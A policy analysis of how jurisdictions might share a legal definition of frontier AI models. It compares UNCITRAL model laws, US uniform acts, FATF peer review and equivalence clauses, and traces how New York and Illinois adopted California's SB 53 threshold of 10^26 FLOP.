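Governments often prefer softer agreements because they are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty and leave room to adjust when circumstances are uncertain. Hard law is more useful when a party could gain by breaking its promise. The game supports both points. A binding rule adds little when using the same number is worth more to the parties than using the number each prefers. If using the same number is worth somewhat less than that, a binding rule could preserve a benefit the parties would otherwise lose.

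The game's weakness is that it models only one move ahead. California might leave a stable match at 10^25 and accept a payoff of 1 for a year or two if it expected the EU to follow it to 10^26, where California would get 3. A large jurisdiction could therefore break up a match that looks self-enforcing.

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, offer four explanations for why states use soft law, and consider simple coordination the least significant. Under their "delegation theory", states choose soft law when they are unsure whether today's rule will still be desirable tomorrow. A state faces little penalty for departing from a non-binding rule, so it can be the first to abandon an outdated one and lead others to a better one without formal renegotiation. A compute threshold is a good example of a rule that may not stay desirable for long.

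According to the "loss avoidance" theory, states that expect many breaches may be better off with a weaker promise than a treaty. A state that breaks a treaty may lose its reputation or suffer retaliation, and the other parties do not gain what it loses. This is also a reason not to put a compute threshold like 10^26 in a treaty, because growth in compute would give the parties good reasons to break it.

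The fourth explanation covers cases where international tribunals and organisations issue non-binding interpretations of binding rules. It hardly applies here, because there is no binding international rule on frontier models to interpret.

Guzman and Meyer also reject the idea that states choose soft law simply because they dislike risk. A non-binding text makes it easier for a state to escape its own promises, but it gives every other state the same freedom. They think hard law has more influence, all else being equal, but argue that a state may accept more demanding terms if the text is non-binding.

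Voluntary compliance can last in areas much more contentious than definitions. The United States signed the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 but never ratified it. As Guzman and Meyer recount, the Reagan administration ruled out ratification but announced it would keep to the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both countries followed them for several years. A departure from a shared definition would be easier to notice than a breach of those limits, because legislatures publish their statutes, while each country had to judge what the other was doing with its missiles.

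### Five instruments compared

| Instrument | Who drafts it | How a jurisdiction adopts it | What the jurisdiction may change | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL model law | Governments, in a UN working group | Its legislature enacts a statute | Anything | A UN recommendation; technical assistance |
| US uniform act | Commissioners whom the states appoint | Each state legislature enacts a statute | Anything | Lobbying by the Uniform Law Commission |
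| Intergovernmental principles | Member governments | It endorses the text, then writes its own rules | All the legal wording | Reputation; occasional assessments |
| Technical standard | National standards bodies | A law or regulator refers to the standard | Whether and how to refer to it | Commercial demand; legal force where a law requires it |
| Principles with peer review | Member governments | It writes rules that meet the principles | The legal wording and much of the policy | Published evaluations and follow-up |

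Regional bodies can issue model laws too, as the Commonwealth of Independent States has done for AI.

### UNCITRAL model laws

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws to remove legal obstacles to trade. Drafting one can take years, as it did for the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers contracts that computer systems form or perform. According to UNCITRAL's guide to the text (2025), the Commission asked its secretariat to explore the subject in 2018, after Czechia made a proposal about smart contracts and AI. Experts met in 2021, and a working group discussed the project's scope in April 2022. Three further sessions, the last in October 2023, produced a set of principles that the secretariat then rewrote as model provisions.

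The Commission adopted the model law by consensus in July 2024. That December, the UN General Assembly recommended that all states give it "favourable consideration" and invited those that used it to report back. A state that ignores the recommendation faces no penalty.

The process took six years, as did an earlier model law on electronic transferable records, such as digital bills of lading. According to the UN General Assembly, UNCITRAL authorised that earlier project in 2011, and the working group spent ten sessions on it before UNCITRAL considered a draft in 2017. Even if training compute only doubled each year, it would grow 64-fold in six years. UNCITRAL's procedure is therefore better suited to a concept or a counting method than to a compute threshold.

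The 2024 text shows how UNCITRAL drafts a definition that many legal systems can use. It defines an "automated system" as a computer system capable of acting "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". UNCITRAL made the term consistent with one in a 2005 UN convention and left out any measure of size. It put two optional provisions in square brackets, with notes explaining which states might want them. Under Article 3, courts are to consider the law's international origin and the need to apply it uniformly.

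UNCITRAL also tries to keep courts' interpretations similar after countries enact a model law. Its page on the Model Law on Electronic Commerce links to a guide for legislators and to CLOUT, a collection of cases on UNCITRAL texts. Courts do not have to follow foreign decisions in the collection, but judges can see how others have interpreted the same words.

The 1996 model law on electronic commerce is UNCITRAL's most encouraging precedent. It gave legislatures a pattern for recognising electronic messages and contracts, and UNCITRAL lists legislation that follows it or shows its influence in 88 states and 171 jurisdictions. The second figure includes 53 jurisdictions in the United States and 13 in Canada, though these enacted national uniform acts that the model law had influenced. For 22 countries, including India and Colombia, UNCITRAL notes an exception for the provisions on certification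 and electronic signatures. The list includes only four EU member states: France, Ireland, Malta and Slovenia. UNCITRAL warns that states may depart from the model and that anyone comparing their laws should check each country's legislation.

The electronic records law has spread more slowly. UNCITRAL lists 13 states that have followed it since 2017, though China's legislation covers only bills of lading and Mauritius's only bills of exchange. Twelve of the 13 enactments date from 2021 or later. GTR's *Digital trade law*, an article in the trade press, reports that the G7 committed to paperless trade in 2021 and that the Commonwealth later set up a working group on legal reform. This support may have helped, but France and the United Kingdom are the only G7 members on UNCITRAL's list.

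A frontier definition would also serve a different purpose from these texts. UNCITRAL's electronic commerce laws validate transactions whose legal status might otherwise be in doubt, so companies have good reason to want them. A frontier definition determines which companies have legal duties. Some developers would still welcome a common definition, but governments would probably find it harder to agree on than the electronic commerce laws.

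### Uniform acts in the United States

The Uniform Law Commission drafts statutes for American states to enact. The states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands appoint its members, who are more than 300 lawyers, judges and law professors. The commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts with a study committee that recommends whether to proceed. A drafting committee then prepares a text, and the full commission debates it. Final approval requires the votes of at least 20 states at an annual meeting.

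An act approved by the commission becomes law in a state only if the legislature enacts it, and the legislature can leave parts out, according to the Goodson Law Library's *Researching uniform laws and model acts* (2008). Lawyers use *Uniform Laws Annotated* to find out which states have adopted an act and how they have varied it. A uniform frontier definition would need a similar record, including every state that had changed the number in brackets.

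The commission has produced more than 200 acts since 1892, and adoption by states has varied widely. UNCITRAL's list shows that 49 states, all except New York, have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Thirty-eight had done so by the end of 2001, but Washington did not until 2020. The older Uniform Sales Act spread much more slowly, reaching 34 states between 1906 and 1947, according to Smythe's *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States*.

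Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, found that states tended to adopt proposed uniform laws where the benefits of uniformity outweighed its drawbacks. In a later summary of the study, Kobayashi explains that states widely adopted acts on matters such as torts and short-term commercial contracts, where a person may not know which state's law will apply and cannot easily settle the question by contract. States tended to reject proposals about large or long-term contracts, where the parties can choose one state's law.

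Definitions of frontier models resemble the subjects on which states wanted uniformity, because a developer releases the same model in every state and cannot contract out of duties that protect the public. Still, most of the study's examples come from private law, where legislators usually care less about which rule they choose than about how to regulate a powerful industry.

The 1996 study also found that states with fewer legislative resources adopted more of the commission's proposals, perhaps because they relied on its drafting. California and New York have large professional legislatures and have already written frontier laws, so a uniform act would probably appeal more to smaller states, few of which host a frontier developer. States also adopt fewer of the acts the commission labels "model" than of those it labels "uniform". It uses "uniform" for acts it wants every state to enact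 and "model" for acts where it does not press for uniformity.

Kobayashi is more critical of the commission in the later article, which examines its two acts on limited liability companies (LLCs). Few states enacted the first act, and the article argues that the 2006 revision repeated many of its problems. It suggests that the commission's political process may undermine uniformity, and that other bodies that draft uniform laws are likely to have the same difficulty. *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1995) found that state LLC laws had become significantly more uniform without central guidance, where uniformity brought a net benefit.

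One business form is weak evidence about uniform acts in general, and the near-universal adoption of the electronic transactions act is evidence to the contrary. But anyone proposing a uniform frontier definition should ask whether it would improve on the three state statutes that already agree. A slightly different definition could make the laws less uniform if only some states adopted it.

### Principles and technical standards

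Intergovernmental principles can reach more countries than any model law. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics applies to all 194 of its member states, according to K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a British research programme's review of non-binding agreements. The recommendation defines AI as systems that can process data "in a way which resembles intelligent behaviour". UNESCO also works with governments to assess their readiness for AI, which puts mild pressure on them to act.

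K4DD calls UNESCO "unquestionably the most influential actor" because of this wide membership. For legal definitions, the OECD has a stronger claim to influence. It has only 38 members, but the Council of Europe's treaty took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, and California's definition of an AI model closely resembles the OECD definition. Legislators have, however, altered the wording as it spread. Endorsement by many governments does not mean that their legislatures will use the text.

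Principles are most useful for agreeing on the concept of a frontier model. Governments can accept a sentence about "the most advanced" general-purpose models without deciding who will have legal duties. They can also publish a threshold as an indication and revise it later.

A technical standard would be a better place for the counting method. The main candidate to write it is SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, set up in 2017. K4DD reports that 60 countries participate through their national standards bodies, and that the committee works by consensus with one vote for each country. A country with no frontier developer would therefore have the same vote as the United States.

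Legislatures adopt a standard through incorporation by reference, in which a statute defines a term by pointing to an outside text. A frontier AI law could keep its own threshold and require developers to count training compute under the standard. This gives the technical experts who write the standard some power over which developers have duties, because a decision to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, for example, can take a model over the threshold. A legislature that wants to keep control can refer to a fixed version of the standard.

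K4DD argues that non-binding rules attract more participants because they are quicker to adopt than binding ones and carry no penalty if broken. Non-binding rules are not always quick to adopt, as UNCITRAL's six-year projects show. Governments can agree on principles faster because they do not have to settle statutory wording, but each must still write its own afterwards.

### Peer review and the virtual-asset precedent

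The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, provides the nearest precedent for a shared definition of a new technology industry. In 2018 it extended its standards to virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, and to virtual asset service providers, which are businesses, such as exchanges, that handle these assets for customers. It explained the requirements in a 2019 interpretive note and clarified both definitions in guidance in 2021.

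FATF's recommendations are not a treaty, but governments have to account for how well they follow them. Assessors evaluate each country, follow up on weaknesses and publish a rating for every recommendation. FATF also publishes a table of the steps its members and other jurisdictions with important virtual-asset markets have taken to regulate those assets. No comparable system exists for frontier AI laws.

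Compliance has improved slowly even with this pressure. 21 Analytics, a company that sells compliance software, reports FATF's 2026 ratings for Recommendation 15, which contains the virtual-asset rules. Of 149 jurisdictions, one was fully compliant, 51 (34%) were largely compliant, 43% were partially compliant and 22% were non-compliant. A year earlier, 40 of 138 (29%) were largely compliant.

The ratings cover the whole of Recommendation 15, including risk assessment, supervision and enforcement, so a poor rating does not show that a country changed the definition. But the ratings do show how far countries can fall short of implementing a standard they have agreed on. FATF (2026) found that 83% of survey respondents had passed legislation for its "travel rule", which requires information about the sender and recipient to accompany a transfer. Almost half of the jurisdictions with such legislation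 had not yet taken supervisory or enforcement action under it.

Some of the difficulty comes from the definition. FATF reports that jurisdictions still struggle to identify the people and companies that carry out the activities of a service provider. The problem is worst in decentralised finance, where software can replace a conventional financial company. FATF's standards apply if someone controls the arrangement, even if that person is hard to identify, but not if it is truly decentralised. Regulators therefore must establish who has control or sufficient influence before they can tell whether the definition applies.

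Of 142 jurisdictions, 44 told the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) that their measures to reduce risk apply to decentralised finance. Only four had required such arrangements to be licensed or registered, and two had licensed or registered any.

Frontier definitions have a similar problem, because few developers publish their training compute. Regulators who share a definition but cannot inspect developers' records might classify the same model differently. An agreement to exchange compute figures in confidence would help, whichever instrument contained the definition.

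FATF's experience also shows that countries can share a definition and disagree about policy. Some license virtual-asset businesses, while others prohibit some or all of them, and FATF accepts both approaches. More than a third of jurisdictions with licensing or registration systems also apply them to certain providers based abroad. Frontier AI laws could likewise share a definition but differ in their duties, exemptions and territorial reach.

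A peer-review system for frontier definitions could start small, with participating regulators classifying the same ten models each year and publishing the reasons for any disagreement. This would test the definitions directly, unlike a general compliance rating. The regulators would need to omit confidential figures or report them as ranges.

### Recognition of equivalence in three states

Jurisdictions can avoid some duplicated work without agreeing on a definition. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each include a form of equivalence recognition, under which a developer may be able to satisfy certain state duties by following a federal standard.

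Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how the clauses work. The responsible state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that wants to use the federal standard then files a declaration choosing it. The state treats the developer as compliant with the corresponding state duties as long as it follows that standard. A developer that breaks the federal standard after choosing it also violates state law.

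The recognition clauses in California and New York cover only reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois also allows recognition for its safety framework and independent audit duties. A developer might therefore use one federal audit to satisfy Illinois but still have to follow California's rules on safety frameworks.

Congress has not enacted a comprehensive AI law, so the clauses are mainly preparation for one. Morrison Foerster suggests they may also protect the state laws. If a developer can satisfy both state and federal law by following the federal rules, a court has less reason to find that federal law implicitly preempts the state law.

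The two laws do not need identical definitions. Suppose a federal rule required incident reports for models above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Every model in California's category would also be in the federal one, so California could recognise federal reports for all of them. If the federal threshold were 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead, only California's law would cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its developer would have no federal report for California to recognise and would have to follow California's rules.

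The relevant measure for recognition is the share of models in the recognising jurisdiction's category that also fall in the other jurisdiction's category. Unlike scope overlap, this share depends on which jurisdiction is recognising the other. The table gives it for the EU and California, using the five invented models and taking Epoch AI's list of real models at face value.

| Arrangement | Invented models | Epoch AI's list |
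|---|---|---|
| California recognises EU compliance | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| The EU recognises Californian compliance | 3 of 4 | 2 of 33 |

On Epoch's list, the scope overlap between the EU and California is only about 0.06, yet California could recognise EU compliance for every frontier model that California covers. If the EU recognised California compliance, this would help with hardly any of the models the EU covers. Recognition therefore works best when the jurisdiction with the narrower category accepts compliance with the rules of the jurisdiction with the wider one. California would still have to decide that the EU's duties were equivalent to its own, and it would need new legislation because its present clauses cover only federal standards.

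Recognition does not help with a model that falls in the gap between two definitions, such as the hypothetical Model A. A developer must also still work out which laws cover its model. If its estimate of training compute is a range that includes California's threshold, the developer remains unsure whether it needs California's recognition.

The clauses also give state officials wide discretion over which federal rules to accept. Illinois could accept a federal rule that New York considers too weak, and developers would then have to follow different procedures under laws with nearly the same definition. The agencies could reduce this risk by publishing shared criteria for judging whether a federal rule is equivalent before any federal law passes.

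In the two-jurisdiction game, recognition raises the payoff for keeping separate thresholds. If the payoff rose from 1 to 2.5, matching thresholds would no longer be stable. Developers may accept this result because they would avoid most of the duplicated work, but it is a poor one for a regulator whose main concern is the models that one of the laws does not cover. Negotiators who want a common threshold might therefore make recognition conditional on progress towards it.

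### Whether an international or uniform definition is under way

The Uniform Law Commission is very unlikely to produce a definition of frontier models in 2026, so it is not worth waiting for one. Its new committees in February covered subjects such as deed fraud, pets in divorce cases and subscription services for cars. By April, its *Study Committees* page listed only one committee devoted to AI, on how state governments use AI. A frontier-model project that began after that could hardly finish the study stage by December 2026, and it would still need a drafting committee and a vote at an annual meeting.

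UNCITRAL has also been working on subjects other than frontier models. When it adopted the automated contracting law in July 2024, it was still working on data contracts and distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies (UN Information Service, 2024). If it had taken up frontier models immediately and worked at its usual pace, it would finish in about 2030. Its mandate is another obstacle, because it exists to harmonise trade law and most duties in frontier laws are about public safety.

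It is less certain whether the G7, the OECD or the rest of the UN is working on a legal definition of frontier models. K4DD's June 2025 review describes the G7's Hiroshima Process on generative AI, the OECD's principles and the work of UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. It mentions no project to write such a definition, but it is a short overview and more than a year old, so it may omit a project or predate one. A government that wants to propose one should first ask the OECD and UN secretariats and the country that holds the G7 presidency whether one already exists.

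Even a G7 or OECD text agreed by December 2026 would need national legislation before it determined any developer's duties. A legislature that wants to act sooner can start by copying a definition from an existing statute.

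## How New York and Illinois came to adopt California's definition

New York and Illinois voluntarily took most of their definition of a frontier model from California, the clearest example so far of such a definition spreading without a common rule to require it. New York's legislature passed its own definition in June 2025, and the state replaced it in March 2026 with one close to California's. Illinois enacted nearly the same text that July.

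### A temporary federal threshold

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP began as a stopgap. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models developers had to report to the government, and to update the criteria regularly. Until the Secretary set the criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

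By then, Senator Scott Wiener of California had used the same number in SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), states that the threshold matches the order's. SB 1047 also repeated the order's description of a large computing cluster, including a networking speed of over 100 gigabits per second. The bill left out the order's lower threshold for biological models, and none of the three state laws has one.

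Wiener told the committee that the largest models of early 2024 were believed to have used about 10^25 FLOP, and that safety tests suggested they were not yet hazardous but showed warning signs. He therefore thought it prudent to require testing once training compute passed 10^26 FLOP. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP ten months after the hearing, but few known models have done so since, and California still uses that threshold.

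The committee also aligned the bill's general description of AI with other texts. It compared definitions from the OECD, the EU, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and California's privacy agency, and quoted the OECD's argument that a shared definition makes laws interoperable. It then took the phrase "engineered or machine-based system" from NIST and most of the rest from the international wording. New York's definition of an AI model now contains the same combination of wording.

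By July 2024, legislators had amended SB 1047 to cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that month that the bill could become a model for other legislatures even if it failed in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous (quoted by CSIS). Although Newsom had objected to the threshold itself, Wiener's next bill kept it.

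### Anthropic's framework and SB 53

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. Wiener agreed to add a revenue test of $100 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July. The analysis notes that Anthropic had recently referred to the same figure.

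Anthropic had published its proposal, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, nine days before the hearing. CSIS explains that the company offered it as a recommendation to state, federal or international legislators, whereas other developers had written frameworks describing their own practices. The timing helped because the committee was looking for a way to protect smaller companies, and the framework offered one.

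The revenue test is the best-documented example of a company influencing the definition. The enacted law raised Anthropic's number to $500 million and also changed the test's effect, so that a frontier developer with less revenue has fewer duties instead of none. Anthropic did not speak for the whole industry, since the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the July bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

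The committee presented the revenue test as a response to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which had warned that compute alone is an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate. But a developer had to meet both the compute and revenue tests, so adding the revenue test could only narrow the law, not extend it to dangerous models trained with little compute, which had been Newsom's concern.

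The July version would also have let California's Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The enacted law leaves any change to the legislature. That gave other states a fixed text to copy, but also made the definition slower to update.

### New York before and after the amendment

| Element | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
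| Compute cost | More than $100 million | No test |
| Distilled models | Covered from $5 million in compute cost | No separate rule |
| Developer's revenue | No test | Above $500 million brings more duties |
| Harm addressed | "Critical harm" | "Catastrophic risk", as in California |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

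CSIS describes the original $100 million test as a minimum cost for each model, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes it as a minimum for a developer's annual spending on compute. Either way, the law would have covered only developers that spent heavily on compute.

The amendment widened coverage in one respect and narrowed it in another. Suppose a company with $50 million in revenue spends $80 million on compute to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The original act would not have covered the company, but under the amended act it is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report. A company with $200 million in revenue that spent $150 million on such a model would have had all the duties in the original act, but now has only those that apply to every frontier developer.

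Governor Kathy Hochul made the amendment a condition of her approval. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, reports that she negotiated it with the legislature before signing the act in December 2025. Legislators introduced the amendment in January, and she signed it in March. The paper calls this a "Sacramento Effect", after the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries.

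New York kept several policies of its own. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must file ownership details. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California protects whistleblowers, while New York's act does not. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, Hochul highlighted the shorter reporting deadline in her signing statement. She could accept California's definition and still present New York's law as stricter in a way voters would understand.

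New York's bill had also influenced California's. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53 with New York's bill and questioned whether 15 days was fast enough for reporting an incident. Wiener then agreed to require notice within 24 hours when an incident posed an imminent danger. New York's amended act also has a 24-hour rule for such cases.

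### Illinois and the federal House draft

California's definition was already in two states' laws by the time Illinois legislated. An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal commentary, describes California's act as a model for Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, and the Senate almost unanimously. The legislature kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the $500 million revenue test, and added annual independent audits.

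Illinois also drew on New York's act. Both acts use the term "large frontier model" without defining it, and two drafting teams are unlikely to have made that mistake independently.

OpenAI endorsed SB 315. Mondaq reports that the company called the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" and described the three states' laws as the beginnings of a de facto national framework. On the day the Illinois House voted, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. Its support probably made the bill easier to pass, but California had enacted the text of the definition eight months earlier, so the endorsement is not evidence that OpenAI shaped it.

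A federal law could still displace the shared definition. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. For three years, it would also preempt state laws that regulate AI models, but not those on how people use AI.

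California, New York and Illinois still share the 10^26 threshold, but the federal government, which first set it, no longer uses it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 creates a voluntary scheme for frontier models and, according to Mondaq, leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

### Why the states converged

Every state started with 10^26 because of Executive Order 14110, but the order doesn't explain why their definitions became so similar. New York's original bill had the same threshold but differed from California's on cost, distillation and revenue, and the order's reporting rule had no revenue test. A change to the definition of catastrophic risk also suggests direct copying. The California committee's amendments of July 2025 reduced the number of deaths or serious injuries in that definition from 100 to 50, and New York and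 Illinois later adopted the lower figure.

Hochul's power to withhold approval best explains why New York changed its definition, since the legislature had already passed a different one. It does not explain why she wanted California's text, but that text was the only frontier definition another state had enacted, and developers were already preparing to comply with it. Illinois then adopted the definition without a comparable public dispute between its governor and legislature.

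Developers had a clear interest in a single standard, but they also wanted lighter duties. New York's amendment gave them both, so it is impossible to tell from that case which mattered more to them. Illinois provides better evidence, because OpenAI supported a law there with an audit duty that California and New York lack. This suggests that OpenAI was willing to accept some additional regulation in exchange for consistency.

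The effect of the preemption threat is harder to assess. CSIS points out that the New York Senate approved its original bill while Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That threat therefore did not stop New York from writing a different definition. In December 2025, the month Hochul signed the act, the White House ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws and proposed limiting federal funds for states with "onerous" ones. This may have strengthened the case for matching California, but the timing alone does not prove it. Illinois later added a demanding new duty, which suggests that avoiding federal attention was not its main aim.

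Personal contacts helped spread the text from state to state. CSIS reports that key state lawmakers coordinated their work. In California, the advocacy groups Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53.

The most convincing account combines these explanations. The federal order supplied a familiar number, California enacted a complete definition, and Hochul used her leverage to replace New York's version with it. Illinois then had two closely matched laws to copy. Company lobbying clearly affected the revenue test, but the evidence that preemption led the states to adopt the same definition is only circumstantial.

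### Bills that did not follow or did not pass

Looking only at the three enacted laws would exaggerate the appeal of California's definition. The table includes the alternatives.

| Bill | Main test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
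| New York RAISE Act, original version | 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, with a rule on distillation | Signed, then replaced before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, amended version | Same as SB 53 | Enacted |
| Illinois HB 3506 | Compute cost | Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Enacted |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Compute cost | Pending |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Same as SB 53 | Pending |
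| Utah HB 286 | At least 10^26 operations; more duties from $500 million in revenue | Not among the three state laws enacted by July 2026 |

Three of the five bills with California's definition, or something very close to it, have become law, while none of the four with a different definition has taken effect. This is only limited evidence for copying California's definition, because the bills also differed in what they required. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and New York's original act would have banned the release of some models. CSIS concludes that the heaviest approaches failed and the more modest ones passed. California's definition may therefore have spread because it came with light duties. The audit requirement in Illinois is evidence that the definition can also pass with a heavier duty, though it is only one case.

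Copying the definition does not guarantee quick passage, as Massachusetts shows. Legislators can also use the definition for local aims. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill Representative Doug Fiefia introduced in January, resembles SB 53 but would also require large frontier developers to publish child protection plans for chatbots that minors are likely to use and that have at least a million monthly users.

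Michigan's bill instead sets a threshold of $5 million per model, which CSIS suggests was meant to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. A legislature worried about cheap, capable models has good reason to reject a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and other states' use of that threshold does not address its concern.

### Whether the same approach would work abroad

The EU's negotiators knew of the American threshold of 10^26 in Executive Order 14110 and used it as a benchmark, but chose 10^25. They probably wanted to cover the most advanced models already in use. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was already above 10^25, whereas Wiener chose 10^26 because it was above any model trained by early 2024. The EU's number also fits its legal concept of a model that matches the most advanced ones. This explanation is based on the size of the models at the time, not on a statement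 by the negotiators.

South Korea's draft decree used 10^26, and the government signed the final decree more than two years after Biden's order. American influence is plausible, especially since South Korea could have chosen the EU's lower number. But the evidence is much weaker than for New York or Illinois, because the draft had little in common with the American definitions apart from the number. The government could have chosen 10^26 simply because it wanted a narrow law, so confirming the influence would require the ministry's own explanation.

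Some of the conditions that helped the American states also exist abroad. The largest developers sell their models in many countries, took part in the debates on both sides of the Atlantic and would welcome a common definition. A foreign legislature can also adopt a shared definition while keeping its own deadlines, penalties and regulator, as New York did.

Other conditions are harder to reproduce. The states could copy each other's wording without translating it or fitting it into a different legal system. They also faced the same Congress, which could override all their laws at once, while no legislature has comparable power over both California and the EU.

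Timing also made the change easier for New York, which amended its definition nine months before its law was due to take effect, when few companies could have built their compliance around the old one. The EU's definition already applies, and changing the statute would reopen a compromise among its institutions and member states. Countries that have not yet defined frontier models can copy a definition more easily, but those comparing California with the EU have to choose between two thresholds. Illinois did not have to make that choice because the two American laws available to it used the same threshold.

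## How shared definitions diverge when they are enacted and interpreted

New York and Illinois took most of their definitions of frontier models from California, but laws based on the same text can still diverge. Legislatures may change the wording, courts and regulators may interpret the same wording differently, or the same definition may trigger different duties. These causes need different remedies, so an analyst has to distinguish between them.

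| Cause | How to detect it | Example from the frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | Compare the texts element by element, then look for a product that each change would add or remove | Illinois adds "researching" a model to the purposes that do not count as deployment |
| Different readings | Ask each regulator to classify the same products, and compare guidance and judgments | New York and Illinois courts could read the undefined term "large frontier model" differently |
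| Different duties | Take a product that both laws cover and list what each law requires | Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California |

Different outcomes across jurisdictions do not always show disagreement about where a model ends. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes the case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that argued its algorithm was separate from its database of faces. Clearview could continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differed.

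### The OECD's definition and its variants

The OECD's definition of an AI system dates from 2019, long before any statute defined a frontier model, so there is more evidence of what happens when legislatures copy it. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, traces almost all legal definitions of AI to four families. One began with a US defence act of 2018 and another with the OECD. A third covers "automated decision systems" and comes from a 2019 US bill that never passed. The fourth covers general-purpose AI, began with the EU's AI Act, and includes California's SB 53.

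The handbook's editors interviewed legislative staff and found that drafters often reuse a definition whole, alter it slightly or combine it with another. Drafters can easily leave out the related terms that limited the definition's scope in the original law.

The OECD has changed its definition once. It introduced the new version in November 2023 and formally adopted it in May 2024, so some sources call it the 2024 definition. The table shows both versions and where the AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and Colorado's AI Act of 2024 differ from the newer one.

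| Element | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | Departures from the 2023 text | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined objectives" | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Colorado: "any explicit or implicit objective" | The 2023 change widens it; Colorado's has no effect |
| Operation | Can make certain outputs | "Infers", from its input, how to generate outputs | Colorado: "inputs" | The 2023 change may exclude some rule-based programs; Colorado's has no effect |
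| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Adds "content", and makes the list open with "such as" | Colorado: "including" | The 2023 change widens it; Colorado's has no effect |
| Influence | "Influencing real or virtual environments" | "Can influence physical or virtual environments" | Council of Europe: "may influence" | Little or none |
| Autonomy | Systems are designed for "varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | EU: part of the main test; Colorado: omitted | The EU's change may narrow it slightly; Colorado's has no effect |
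| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Systems vary in adaptiveness after deployment | EU: a system "may exhibit adaptiveness"; Colorado: omitted | None |

The OECD's revision changed coverage more than any of the three adopters did. Under the 2019 text, someone could argue that a program that sets its own goals is not an AI system, because no human defined its objectives. The 2023 text rules out that argument but is less clear. Margaret Mitchell, who reviews it in the handbook, asks what an "implicit objective" is. She suggests it could be a step the system works out itself, such as fetching bread when asked for a sandwich, but she is not sure the OECD meant this.

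Adding "content" made less difference than it appears to. Nathan Walker, another contributor, argues that a definition without the word can still cover generative AI, because models generate text and images by prediction. The addition still removes a doubt that a developer might have raised in court.

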